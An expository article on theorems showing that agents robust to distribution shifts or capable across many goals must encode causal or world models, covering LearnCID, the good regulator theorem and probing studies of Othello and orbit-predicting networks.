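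The painkiller example showed this for the clinic's records, from which no algorithm could guarantee a regret below 0.1. The theorem extends this conclusion to every learning method and to almost every environment that meets its assumptions, so a larger network would not help. Richens and Everitt call this a hidden causal discovery problem, because a task that looks like ordinary prediction requires finding the direction of cause and effect.

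The problem's difficulty depends on what data the algorithm receives from the target settings. In *domain generalisation*, it typically receives none, so if it has observations from only one source, it needs an extra assumption to find the direction of an arrow. In *unsupervised domain adaptation*, it receives unlabelled examples from the target, such as a list of patients' symptoms without diagnoses. These can be enough, as in the vaccine example.

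An algorithm can also adapt well because its designers built in the right assumption. If it always treats diseases as causes and symptoms as effects, it will adapt well in the clinic but badly wherever symptoms cause diseases. Its policies would still determine the causal model, as the theorem requires, but part of that model would have come from its designers instead of the training data.

The limit applies to guarantees that cover all mixtures of local interventions. An algorithm that faces fewer kinds of shift may not need the complete model. Richens and Everitt expect that its policies would still contain some causal knowledge, but leave how much to future work. They suggest that researchers could prove certain kinds of transfer learning impossible by using known results about when causal discovery is impossible.

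The theorems also help explain how causal models might arise in systems that nobody designed to have them. Training an agent for high reward across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, because it cannot do well in all of them without one. But Richens and Everitt note that the incentive is not enough by itself, because an agent cannot learn which of several causal models is true if its training data fit them all equally well.

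## What does the result assume about the environment?

The guessing game and the clinic both meet the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem. Some of these conditions only keep the proof simple, but others exclude a large share of real tasks.

### Which variables the model must include

Richens and Everitt assume that the environment has finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values. For example, a symptom can be absent, mild or severe, but a temperature cannot vary continuously. They assume this for simplicity, but the proof as written relies on it because the observer finds the entries of each probability table one at a time.

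The variables must also include every common cause of any two of them, though the agent doesn't have to see these causes. Richens and Everitt argue that a suitable set of variables always exists, since every statistical association has some causal explanation. But the observer has to know what the variables are, and leaving one out can produce a wrong model.

Suppose a gene causes both a disease and a symptom. The half of the population with the gene has both, and everyone else has neither. An observer who overlooks the gene will find that setting either variable leaves the probability of the other at 50%, and will correctly conclude that neither causes the other. Multiplying the two variables' probability tables then gives a 25% chance of having the disease without the symptom, which never happens.

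### Which changes count as shifts

The shifts the theorem considers do not include new variables, changed goals or *selection bias*. For example, a hospital's records have selection bias if they cover only people who were ill enough to be admitted.

These exclusions matter less than they might seem to. The theorem requires an agent to handle at least the mixtures of local interventions, so an agent that can also handle selection bias still meets the condition. Mixtures can also produce any probability distribution over the chance variables, because a hard intervention can fix all of those variables at any combination of values, and such interventions can be mixed in any proportions. On changes of goal, *General agents contain world models* (2025) concludes that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new tasks.

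A shift's description can contain more information than its effect on the probabilities. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a fair coin that comes up heads 75% of the time after someone interferes with it. The interference might turn half of the tails into heads, or it might turn all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Nobody could distinguish the two by comparing how often the coin lands heads before and after, but they would have different effects on a coin that always landed heads. The first would leave it at 100% heads, and the second would reduce it to 50%. The agent in the theorem doesn't face this ambiguity, because it receives a description of the shift.

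### Agents that are robust to fewer shifts

A more demanding condition is that the agent adapts to shifts in every chance variable, including hidden ones. In the clinic example, how much we could still learn about the environment from an agent that is robust to fewer shifts depends on which variable shifts.

Suppose the doctor adapts only to changes in the disease. The observer asks about mixtures of do(Y = 1) and do(Y = 0) in which a proportion q of patients are ill. The doctor starts treating patients with the symptom at q = 1/22 and those without it at q = 27/34. Let s be the probability of the symptom in ill patients and s′ its probability in healthy ones. Since treatment gains 0.7 for an ill patient and loses 0.3 for a healthy one, the two switching points give

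0.7 × (1/22) × s = 0.3 × (21/22) × s′

0.7 × (27/34) × (1 − s) = 0.3 × (7/34) × (1 − s′)

The only solution is s = 0.9 and s′ = 0.1. These differ, so the disease causes the symptom. The observer can then find the natural disease rate by mixing the unshifted clinic with do(Y = 0). The doctor starts treating patients with the symptom when the unshifted clinic has a weight of 1/11. The natural rate is therefore (1/22)/(1/11) = 0.5, and the observer has recovered the whole model from shifts in one variable.

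Now suppose the doctor adapts only to changes in the symptom, such as the painkiller. Imagine a second clinic in which 40% of patients have the disease, and the symptom occurs in 75% of ill patients and a third of healthy ones. The best decisions there are the same as in the original clinic after every shift of this kind. To see why, consider the total benefit of treating each group, averaged over all patients:

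| | Original clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Treating patients with the symptom | 0.7 × 0.45 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.15 |
| Treating patients without it | 0.7 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.45 = −0.1 | 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.05 |

Every figure for the second clinic is half that for the original. A shift in the symptom only moves patients between the two groups, so the ratio stays the same, and treatment is worthwhile in one clinic exactly when it is in the other. The observer therefore cannot learn how common the disease is, but can still learn that the symptom doesn't cause the disease, because the doctor starts treating patients without the symptom when enough of them have taken the painkiller.

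### Tasks in which one policy is always best

The result assumes *domain dependence*, which means that no single policy is always best. The observer relies on this to make the agent switch decisions. The assumption would fail if treatment were free and harmless, because the clinic could then always treat everyone, and the doctor would not need to know anything about the disease.

Domain dependence also rules out tasks in which the agent sees everything that affects its utility. A doctor whose laboratory test reveals who is ill can be perfectly robust without knowing how common the disease is or what symptoms it causes.

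### What "almost all" leaves out

The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, and Richens and Everitt give an example of an exception. The utility equals D + Y, where D is the agent's decision and Y is normally distributed with a mean of zero. A variable X affects the utility only by setting the variance of Y. Changing X changes how much the utility varies but not its average, so we cannot learn anything about X from the agent's decisions.

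This example also breaks two of the other assumptions. Y has infinitely many possible values, and the task isn't domain dependent, because the highest available D is best whatever Y is. The gene that made the loss from an untreated disease more variable is a better example, because the clinic's best policy still depends on how common the disease is.

Exceptions may be more common in practice than the phrase "almost all" suggests. The proof treats every entry in the utility table as a separate number that can take any value. But people often write objectives as sums of separate costs, and these sums are among the exceptions. For example, the registration fee that differs between patients is an ancestor of the utility, but no decision depends on it. The doctor therefore doesn't need to know how many patients pay the higher fee, and the observer cannot learn it. For such objectives, we can expect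 a robust agent to know only about the causes of utility that affect which decision is best.

### Actions that change the environment

The strongest assumption is that the task is unmediated, meaning that the arrow D → U is the only directed path from the decision to the utility. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, points out that this limits the theorem to a narrow set of tasks. It covers most prediction and classification, but not the tasks of a self-driving car that affects the traffic around it or a factory robot that moves objects. It therefore excludes most control problems and most of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards.

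The proof assumes that the task is unmediated when it compares two decisions. In an unmediated task, the agent's decision doesn't change the environment's probabilities, so the two decisions differ only through the utility function, which the observer knows. If the decision changes the environment, each decision has its own set of unknown probabilities, and the point at which the agent switches from one decision to the other depends on both sets. Richens and Everitt expected their theorems to extend to mediated tasks because they thought the assumption did little more than simplify the proofs.

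Ceriscioli and Mohan addressed this problem with LearnCID, an algorithm that learns a causal influence diagram from an agent's decisions. Their May 2025 workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, illustrates mediation with an AI system that controls a garden sprinkler. The system observes the month, M, which affects the chance of rain, R. Both the rain and the decision whether to run the sprinkler, D, affect whether the grass is wet, W. The utility, U, is higher if the grass is wet and lower if the sprinkler runs. The arrows are M → D, M → R, R → W, D → W, W → U and D → U. The task is mediated because the decision affects the utility through the wetness of the grass, along the path D → W → U.

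### How LearnCID works

LearnCID assumes that the agent decides optimally after every mixture of local interventions. As in the unmediated case, the observer knows the variables and the utility function, and the variables include all common causes. The observer must also know the decision's *Markov blanket* (its parents, its children and the children's other parents), all the arrows among these variables, and the probability table of every chance variable that the decision directly affects.

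Like Richens and Everitt's procedure, the algorithm then works outward from the utility, finding each variable's table and parents from the points at which the agent switches decisions. It skips the variables that the decision affects directly, because their tables have already been found, and handles last the variables that affect the utility only through what the agent observes.

In the worst case, the running time includes a factor of b²ⁿ, where n is the number of variables and b is the largest number of values any of them can take. For 20 yes-or-no variables, this factor is about a trillion.

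The Markov blanket in the sprinkler example includes every other variable, so the observer has to know in advance the whole graph and how rain and the sprinkler affect the grass. The only things left to learn are how often it rains in each month and how often each month occurs.

Suppose wet grass adds 1 to the agent's utility, running the sprinkler subtracts 0.3, and the grass is wet only if it rains or the sprinkler runs. It rains on 20% of days in dry months, so the agent runs the sprinkler in those months. The observer mixes a dry month, with weight q, with the intervention do(W = 1), under which the grass is wet anyway. The sprinkler is then needed to wet the grass with probability 0.8q. The agent runs it when 0.8q exceeds 0.3, so its decision switches at q = 0.375. The observer concludes that the chance of a day without rain in a dry month is 0.3/0.375 = 0.8.

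Now suppose it rains on 90% of days in wet months, so the agent leaves the sprinkler off. LearnCID has to find a fixed value of W for which running the sprinkler would be best. No such value exists, because once W is fixed, the sprinkler can't affect the grass and running it still lowers utility by 0.3. The task therefore violates Ceriscioli and Mohan's assumption that no decision is best for every combination of values of the utility's other parents. They note that this assumption is equivalent to domain dependence in unmediated tasks but not always in mediated ones. The sprinkler task is still domain dependent, because the best policy depends on how likely rain is.

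The observer can avoid the problem here by using do(R = 0) as the second shift. With weight q on the wet month, the chance of no rain is 1 − 0.9q, and the agent switches when this equals 0.3, at q = 7/9. The observer can then calculate the chance of rain in the wet month as 0.7/(7/9) = 0.9.

Ceriscioli and Mohan's worked example is the guessing game, except that the guess also affects X. An early version of their paper gives the utility as "D AND Y". With that utility, a guess of 1 would never be worse than a guess of 0, so the task would not be domain dependent. The later version gives a utility of 1 when D equals Y and 0 otherwise, which fits their numbers.

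### What the decisions cannot reveal

Ceriscioli and Mohan summarise their result as a proof that adaptable agents must have learned the causal model of their environment even under mediation. The workshop version of LearnCID recovers less, because it takes the tables of the decision's direct effects as input instead of learning them. In the guessing game, it learns how X affects Y but not how the guess affects X.

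The agent's decisions may not contain the missing information, so a better algorithm would not solve this problem. Suppose one sprinkler raises the chance of wet grass on a rainless day from 0 to 0.8. A second sprinkler, in a garden with more dew, raises it from 0.2 to 1. Rain always wets the grass in both gardens. Both sprinklers raise the chance by 0.8 on rainless days, so the agent should make the same decisions in both gardens after every mixture of local interventions. But if the sprinkler runs on a rainless day, the grass stays dry 20% of the time in the first garden and never in the second.

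This doesn't depend on the particular utility. For given values of the other causes of W, the agent's choice depends on the difference in expected utility between running the sprinkler and leaving it off. That gives the observer one equation with two unknowns, the probabilities of wet grass with and without the sprinkler. Interventions on W don't help, because fixing W removes both unknowns, and swapping wet and dry gives the same equation in another form.

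A robust agent in a mediated task must therefore know how its options compare, but it may not know exactly what each one does. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to study the agent's influence on the world through its decisions. In the recommender example, the posts that the system shows directly affect the user's later opinions. An observer would need to know how posts change opinions before using LearnCID, but this may be what they want to find out.

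### Environments with several agents

LearnCID also applies when several agents act in the same environment, as long as one of them is robust. Ceriscioli and Mohan treat the other agents' decisions as chance variables. If the observer knows what each of these other agents sees, the observer can assign each one any policy that depends on all of that agent's observations. Otherwise, the observer can assume that each of them follows some fixed but unknown policy of this kind, and learn the policy along with the rest of the model.

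In one example, two agents share a utility function, and the second observes a variable Z before it decides. An outside observer uses the first agent's decisions under shifts in the environment to work out which of the variables X, Y and Z affect each other. From these, the observer learns that X is a parent of Y and Z is not. Once the observer has the whole model, they can also calculate the second agent's best policy, even if that agent isn't robust.

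This method requires the other agents to keep the same policies while the environment shifts. If they also adapted, each shift would change several mechanisms at once, and the observer could not attribute the first agent's response to the original shift alone.

### Repeated decisions

Many agents act repeatedly and see only part of their environment. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, represents such a task as a series of states, each depending only on the previous state and action. Ceriscioli and Mohan apply LearnCID to two consecutive steps at a time. They drop the first reward and treat the first action as a chance variable with a fixed policy, then study the agent's decision at the second step. If the environment works the same way at every step, the arrows they find apply throughout.

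This lets LearnCID recover some of what it otherwise could not. Because the first action is now a chance variable, the observer can intervene on it and learn how it affects the next state. The observer still needs to know in advance about any effects an action has within the same step.

LearnCID also finds causal relations between variables at the same step. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) notes that the probabilities of moving from one state to the next may not be enough to determine these relations. LearnCID can recover them because it assumes that the agent adapts to shifts in individual variables.

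However, the reduction to two steps keeps only the reward at the second step, so the observer needs to know which action is best for that reward alone. An agent that maximises its total reward over time might give up some reward now to reach a better state later, and its decisions could then mislead the observer.

Environments that change over time require more from the agent. In one of Ceriscioli and Mohan's examples, irrigation makes a farm's soil wetter in the dry season but has almost no effect in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated. An observer who studied two rainy days would conclude that irrigation doesn't affect the soil. The observer could include the date among the variables, but the agent would then have to be robust to interventions on the date. Alternatively, the observer could repeat the procedure for each pair of days, which generally requires a separate policy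 oracle each time.

An agent that already has the causal model can also plan when it doesn't know which shift has occurred. In their 2026 paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan consider a delivery rover that moves from a city with mild weather to a place with different friction and visibility. The rover assigns a probability to every combination of state and shift, and updates these probabilities after each observation. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, for tasks with a limited number of steps, the value of the best plan is still a piecewise linear and convex function of these probabilities, meaning the maximum of a set of linear functions. Standard planning methods for POMDPs rely on this property. The rover must start with a set of possible shifts, and the proof doesn't show how it could acquire the causal model.

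## What does the result assume about the agent, and does the agent hold a model inside?

In Richens and Everitt's proofs, a robust agent is a policy oracle, which is a function that takes a description of a shift and returns a policy. A doctor, a neural network and a printed table of instructions could all be policy oracles, so the theorems apply to any architecture and any method of training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a policy oracle, and calls it "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal after every shift. Few real systems behave like policy oracles, though, and the definition doesn't specify what happens inside one that does.

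### What a policy oracle has to be able to do

The oracle learns about a shift directly, not through any variable in the diagram. A doctor who cannot see the symptom can still respond to the news that a vaccine has halved the disease rate. The proof relies on this, because the observer often hides all of the agent's observations and then looks for the exact mixture of shifts at which the agent changes its decision.

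The result also assumes that the agent can cope when an observation is hidden. Richens and Everitt count hiding an observation as a local intervention, but it doesn't fit their definition, because it removes an arrow into the decision instead of changing a variable's value. A doctor can say what they would do without examining the patient, but a neural network that has always received an image may behave erratically without one, even if it copes with every change in what the images show.

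The observer also has to know the agent's utility function. An observer who thought that treatment cost 0.2 instead of 0.3 would conclude from the doctor's switch at q = 0.6 that a third of patients were ill instead of half. In the clinic, the observer could avoid this mistake by asking about mixtures of do(Y = 1) and do(Y = 0). The observer knows what share of patients are ill in each mixture, so seeing the doctor start treating when this share reaches 30% reveals how the doctor weighs the costs. But the observer still needs to know which variables the doctor cares about.

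Finally, the regret bound has to hold for every shift in the set. There are infinitely many mixtures, so no finite series of tests can confirm that an agent meets this condition, and exceeding the bound under a single shift violates it. Within each shift, however, the bound limits only the average regret across patients, so a low bound guarantees little about rare cases. A doctor who makes the wrong decision about one patient in a thousand has a regret of at most 0.0007.

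### Agents that find out about changes for themselves

Real agents learn about changes through their senses, which are part of the environment. Richens and Everitt reply that being told about a shift can only make the task easier. An agent that can handle a shift without being told about it could also handle it when told, by ignoring the information. Any knowledge an agent needs for known shifts is therefore also necessary for unknown ones. They add that the theorem covers an agent that guesses the shift from what it sees and acts on the guess, as long as its regret stays within the bound.

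The reply is logically sound, but an agent that relies on its observations usually can't meet a low bound on regret, because regret compares the agent with the best policy for someone who knows the shift. For example, two shifts might both give every patient in the clinic the symptom, but all the patients are ill under one and healthy under the other. The doctor sees the same thing in both cases, so the doctor has to treat with the same probability t. The regret is 0.7(1 − t) if the patients are ill and 0.3t if they are healthy. The best compromise is to treat with probability 0.7, which gives a regret of 0.21 in both cases.

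Neither a perfect causal model nor more patients would help this doctor, because the patients all look alike. The same problem arises whenever the observer hides all of the agent's inputs. An agent that doesn't know the shift then has to follow the same policy every time, but domain dependence means that no single decision is always best. No such agent can meet a small bound, so for small bounds the reply is only vacuously true.

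An agent that sees the results of its decisions can do better, but it may learn its causal information from those results instead of knowing it beforehand. For example, a program could treat half of the first thousand patients at random. Separately for patients with and without the symptom, it could compare the average loss with treatment to the average loss without it, then use whichever option had the lower loss. This program would adapt to almost any lasting shift without any initial causal knowledge.

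A fairer standard would compare an agent that has limited information with the best policy available given the same observations. The planner Ceriscioli and Mohan proposed in 2026 can meet such a standard because it updates its beliefs about the shift after each observation.

Suppose the doctor in the clinic knows that one of two equally likely things has happened. Either every patient has taken the painkiller, so nobody has the symptom, or a vaccine has eliminated the disease, so 10% of patients have the symptom for other reasons. A single patient with the symptom would prove the vaccine explanation. Each patient without it multiplies the odds in favour of the painkiller explanation by 1/0.9. Half of the patients are ill if they have taken the painkiller, so treatment is worthwhile once that explanation has a probability above 0.6. If the first four patients have no symptom, the probability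 reaches 0.604, and the doctor should start treatment with the fourth patient. If the painkiller was the cause, the decisions about the first three patients each had a regret of 0.2, even though the doctor made the best use of the evidence.

This doctor's decisions depend on how often healthy people have the symptom, so an observer could still learn something about the causal model from those decisions. Richens and Everitt's theorems do not show how much.

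### A robust agent that stores no causal graph

If an agent meets all of the conditions, its policies carry the same information as the causal model, but this doesn't show whether the agent contains that model.

In the guessing game, the agent guesses the value of Y, which X causes, without seeing either variable. Each variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, swap its two values, fix it at 0 or fix it at 1. This gives sixteen combinations. An agent could store one number for each combination, equal to how much more a guess of 0 would earn on average than a guess of 1. The number is 0.4 for do(X = 0), −0.8 for do(X = 1) and −1 for do(Y = 1). When the observer describes a mixture, the agent multiplies each number by the weight of its combination, adds the results, and guesses 0 if the total is positive. With a weight of 5/7 on do(X = 0) and 2/7 on do(Y = 1), the total is zero,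 so the agent switches guesses exactly where it should.

This agent is perfectly robust. An observer could work out from its guesses that X causes Y and that X is naturally 0 in 80% of cases, but only by solving equations that the agent never solves. The agent stores no causal arrow and no probability for X, and it cannot answer questions about X.

When people say that an agent has a world model, they usually mean that part of the agent represents the environment and that the agent consults this part when making decisions. That is a claim about the agent's structure, whereas Richens and Everitt's theorems concern its behaviour. *General agents contain world models* acknowledges the same limit for a related theorem, which shows that an agent's policy encodes a model but not that the agent uses one to plan.

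The behavioural result still shows that the facts recovered about a particular environment come from the agent's decisions and not from the procedure, because the same procedure works for every robust agent and every environment that meets the assumptions. A network computes its decisions from its internal activations, so the activations must carry this information too. This may be enough for someone who wants to learn about a disease from a skilled doctor, or about a physical system from the AI that controls it, but locating and editing a network's model also requires knowing about its structure.

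An agent with limited memory has to compress what it knows, which is also a practical reason to expect something more compact than a table. For 20 yes-or-no variables, the table in the example would need 4²⁰ entries, or about 1.1 trillion. A causal network in which each variable has at most three parents would need at most 160 probabilities. A causal model is one way to compress this knowledge, but the theorem does not show that it is the only way.

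### Acting as if one had beliefs

Economists and philosophers have long inferred hidden beliefs and goals from choices. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences between gambles with known probabilities satisfy certain axioms of consistency, the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Leonard Savage later proved a similar result for situations where the probabilities are not given, in which the agent's preferences determine both a utility function and a set of beliefs.

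By these *representation theorems*, a person who satisfies the axioms acts as if they were maximizing expected utility. They can do so without ever having calculated an expected utility, just as the agent with sixteen numbers can be robust without storing a causal graph.

Savage's axioms require an agent to be consistent, but not to be right about the world. *General agents contain world models* gives the example of an agent that acts purely at random. An observer may be able to assign it a utility function and a world model that fit its behaviour, even though the agent didn't need to learn anything about the world to act that way. Richens and Everitt instead assume that the agent succeeds in the real environment, as measured by a utility function the observer already knows, so the model they recover has to be accurate.

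We could weaken this assumption and require only that the agent does well according to its own beliefs. The same kind of procedure would then reveal those beliefs, true or false. For example, a doctor who wrongly thought that the symptom caused the disease would make decisions to match, and the observer would recover an arrow pointing the wrong way. This could be useful for finding out what an agent believes, but it assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be evidence that the agent has one.

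### The good regulator theorem and its repair

Conant and Ashby (1970) proved much less than they claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure.

A thermostat illustrates the argument. The outside temperature is the state of the system, the heater setting is the regulator's response, and the two together determine the indoor temperature. The regulator aims to minimise the indoor temperature's *entropy*, a measure of its unpredictability. Suppose that on cold days the thermostat sometimes produces 19 degrees and sometimes 20, and that 20 is more common over the whole year. Always producing 20 on cold days would make the indoor temperature more predictable, so this thermostat isn't optimal. An optimal one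 produces a single indoor temperature for each outside temperature. If several heater settings would do this equally well, choosing between them at random adds needless complexity, so the simplest regulator always uses the same setting for a given outside temperature. Its response is then a function of the state of the system, which is all that "model" means in the proof.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the regulator in the proof sees the state directly, so a device that just copied its input would count as a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, from January 2025, removes the assumption that the state and the response fully determine the outcome, but its notion of a model is no more demanding.

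Wentworth's repair begins by giving the regulator partial information about the state. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it first worked out the probability of each possible state and based its response only on those probabilities. This is still a claim about behaviour, so Wentworth adds a delay to reach a claim about what the regulator stores. The regulator receives some information and has to choose what to remember before it finds out which problem it has to solve.

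Suppose a doctor runs a test with three possible results, which put the probability of disease at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The doctor writes a note about the result. A colleague later reads the note, finds out what treatment costs that day, and decides whether to treat. If the cost is always 0.3, the note only needs to separate the lowest result from the other two, because the colleague should treat at both 0.5 and 0.9. If the cost is sometimes 0.7, the colleague should treat only at 0.9 on those days, so the note has to distinguish all three results.

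Wentworth assumes that the regulator decides optimally and stores as little information as it can while doing so. He also assumes that the later problems are varied enough that any two different sets of beliefs about the state lead to different best answers on at least one problem. The regulator's memory must then match its probabilities for the state one to one. Storing a difference between two observations that lead to the same probabilities would waste memory, and failing to distinguish two that lead to different probabilities would make the regulator choose suboptimally on some later problem.

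Unlike Richens and Everitt's theorem, this result is about what an agent holds inside. But it requires the agent to store only its beliefs about the current state, not a model of how the environment responds to interventions. The agent can store these beliefs in any code, so the doctor's note could say "red", "green" or "blue". Networks also don't always store as little as possible. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a post from December 2025, explains a related result, the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. It shows that the amount of information a controller has about its environment limits how much the controller can gain from observing it. This theorem also concerns the amount of information and not its form.

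Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, accept that the model may be only an observer's interpretation of the agent. They say that an agent regulates successfully if there is a set of good joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. For each state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that occur alongside it in this set and treat the list as the agent's belief. Because the pair never leaves the set, these beliefs stay consistent as new information arrives, and the agent always "believes" that its goal is satisfied. They prove that an agent regulates successfully if and only if an observer can interpret it in this way.

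The same theorem applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its supposed belief that the world is in a condition where the door stays open never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and conclude that some models are trivial. Richens and Everitt rule out such cases by requiring the agent to change its decision correctly after many different shifts, which a doorstop cannot do.

### What trained networks represent

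Whether trained networks contain world models is therefore partly an empirical question. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data didn't show the board, but the researchers could infer the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activations. When they changed those activations to represent a different board, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match, even for positions that didn't occur in the training games. Richens and Everitt compare what the network learned to a causal model.

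*General agents contain world models* is more cautious about this method. Researchers usually train a separate program, called a *probe*, to read a network's activations, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the network or the probe. The paper also warns that the reasoning can be circular, because expecting a network to respond consistently when someone edits its representation of the world comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. This matters less if researchers test for consistency instead of assuming it, as with the Othello network, which could have failed the test but passed.

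In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network further on small sets of examples from new tasks and examined how it generalised, rather than looking inside it. If a network has learned how a domain works, it should generalise in ways consistent with how that domain works.

Vafa and colleagues' main example was a network with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as a simple function of the masses and the distance. Its predictions were poor. They searched for the formula that best described these predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law,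 and three left out distance. The same search found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The team also tested networks on Othello. A transformer trained on the game was no better than an untrained one at giving the same answer for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board (0.703 against 0.708, where 1 is perfect). When the researchers trained another kind of network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so the network had recovered enough of the board for its original task. These findings are compatible with the 2022 study, because a probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use when it learns something new.

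Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. The network began training without any information about which symbols stood for nearby places, and it never fully learned this. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. Their network then learned to fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue the curve, much as Kepler would have.

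When they also restricted the network to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of gravitational force. Over short intervals, Newton's law makes a planet's next position depend only on its current position and the one before, so learning the law helps a network that has little other data. With a long history available, a network can predict the next position by extending the curve of the orbit, without representing forces at all. Accurate predictions of undisturbed orbits therefore don't show which of the two models a network has learned.

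### Do the orbit networks contradict the theorem?

Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted orbits well without learning Newtonian mechanics. It isn't a counterexample to Richens and Everitt's theorem, because the theorem doesn't apply to it. The researchers tested its predictions on new solar systems of the same kind as those in its training data, not after interventions. The network also had no input for describing a shift, so it wasn't a policy oracle.

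The theorem does not cover changes of task, and predicting forces is a different task. The network also needed further training to do it, so the result depends on how the network learns as well as on what it already knew. A network could also be robust without representing forces. If it correctly predicted a planet's next position after every change to the masses and earlier positions, its predictions would carry the same information as the causal model of those variables, even if nothing inside it resembled a force.

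The theorem suggests that a network's predictions should go wrong after some intervention if they don't encode how each position depends on earlier ones. One way to test this would be to give a planet a sudden push. A network that fits a single ellipse to all the positions in its history would combine those from before and after the push, so its predictions should be wrong until the old positions drop out. A network that applies Newton's law to the last two positions should predict correctly again once it has two positions on the new orbit.

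## Does achieving many goals also require a world model?

Many AI systems face new tasks rather than new environments. A household robot, for example, stays in one house but receives new instructions every day. *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt, keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. It proves that if an agent does well enough at every goal in a large set, an observer can work out an approximate model of the environment from the agent's choices.

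### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment is a *controlled Markov process*. It has finite sets of states and actions, and a transition probability P_ss′(a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Unlike a Markov decision process, it has no built-in reward. The theorem assumes that these probabilities never change and that the agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can reach every state from every other. A world model here is an estimate of all the transition probabilities, which is enough to simulate the environment under any policy.

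In the simplest goals, the agent must reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A *sequential goal* is a list of such goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its *depth*, n, is the length of the list. A *composite goal* lets the agent choose between several sequential goals, and its depth is that of the longest. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how hard the repair is and how hard the engineer is to find.

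The agent's *failure rate*, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. For every goal of depth n or less, its policy π must satisfy

P(success | π) ≥ (1 − δ) × max over π′ of P(success | π′)

This limits the ratio of the agent's success rate to the best policy's, whereas the earlier regret bounds limited a difference. If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time.

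### How accurate the model must be

The main theorem applies to any such agent that doesn't choose at random and whose goals have a depth greater than 1. Its policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1 if the agent achieves goals of depth 51 as often as possible. If the agent succeeds only half as often as possible, the same bound holds at depth 101, since √(0.5/(100 × 0.5)) = 0.1. For any failure rate below 1, the bound shrinks to zero as the depth increases.

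The guarantee is weak for rare events. With a depth of 51 and no failures, the error bound for a transition with probability 0.01 is about 0.02, twice the probability. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that this agent's world model distinguishes a 1% risk from no risk.

### Goals that reveal a probability

Suppose a robot can press a button that restarts a stopped machine 70% of the time. The robot can also stop the machine again, so it can try as often as it likes. An observer who doesn't know the success rate gives the robot an either-or goal: turn left and then restart the machine at most k times in ten attempts, or turn right and then restart it more than k times. The turn has no effect on the machine, but it commits the robot to one option before the first attempt.

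There is no time limit, so the robot can always make all ten attempts. Its chance of success depends only on the button.

| k | Chance of at most k restarts | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The observer raises k from 0 and sees the robot switch from right to left at k = 7, which is the median number of restarts, so the button must work between about 64.5% and 74.1% of the time. With 1,000 attempts instead of ten, the range would be about 0.1 percentage points wide.

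A robot that makes mistakes may switch at the wrong point, but not by much. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could still turn right at k = 7, because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62. At every other value of k, it has to choose the better option. As the number of attempts grows, the share that succeed becomes more predictable, so most either-or goals have one option almost certain to succeed and one almost certain to fail. Even an agent with a high failure rate must choose the better option for those goals.

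N attempts correspond to a depth of 2N + 1, so the goals in this example have a depth of 21. They are also complicated, because the two options together cover all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that much simpler goals are enough. The robot could choose between failing on the first attempt (probability 0.3) and succeeding several times in a row. It would prefer three successes (0.343) to that failure, but not four (0.240). If P is the probability that the button works, these two choices show that 1 − P is between P⁴ and P³, so P is between about 0.682 and 0.724. For goals like these and a fixed failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n.

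### Agents that care only about the next step

A second theorem in *General agents contain world models* shows that *myopic* agents, which pursue only immediate outcomes, don't need a world model. Suppose the robot has two restart buttons and its only goal is to have the machine running at the next step. It has to know which button is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work. If both are equally likely to work, always pressing the first one is optimal, whether they work 1% or 99% of the time.

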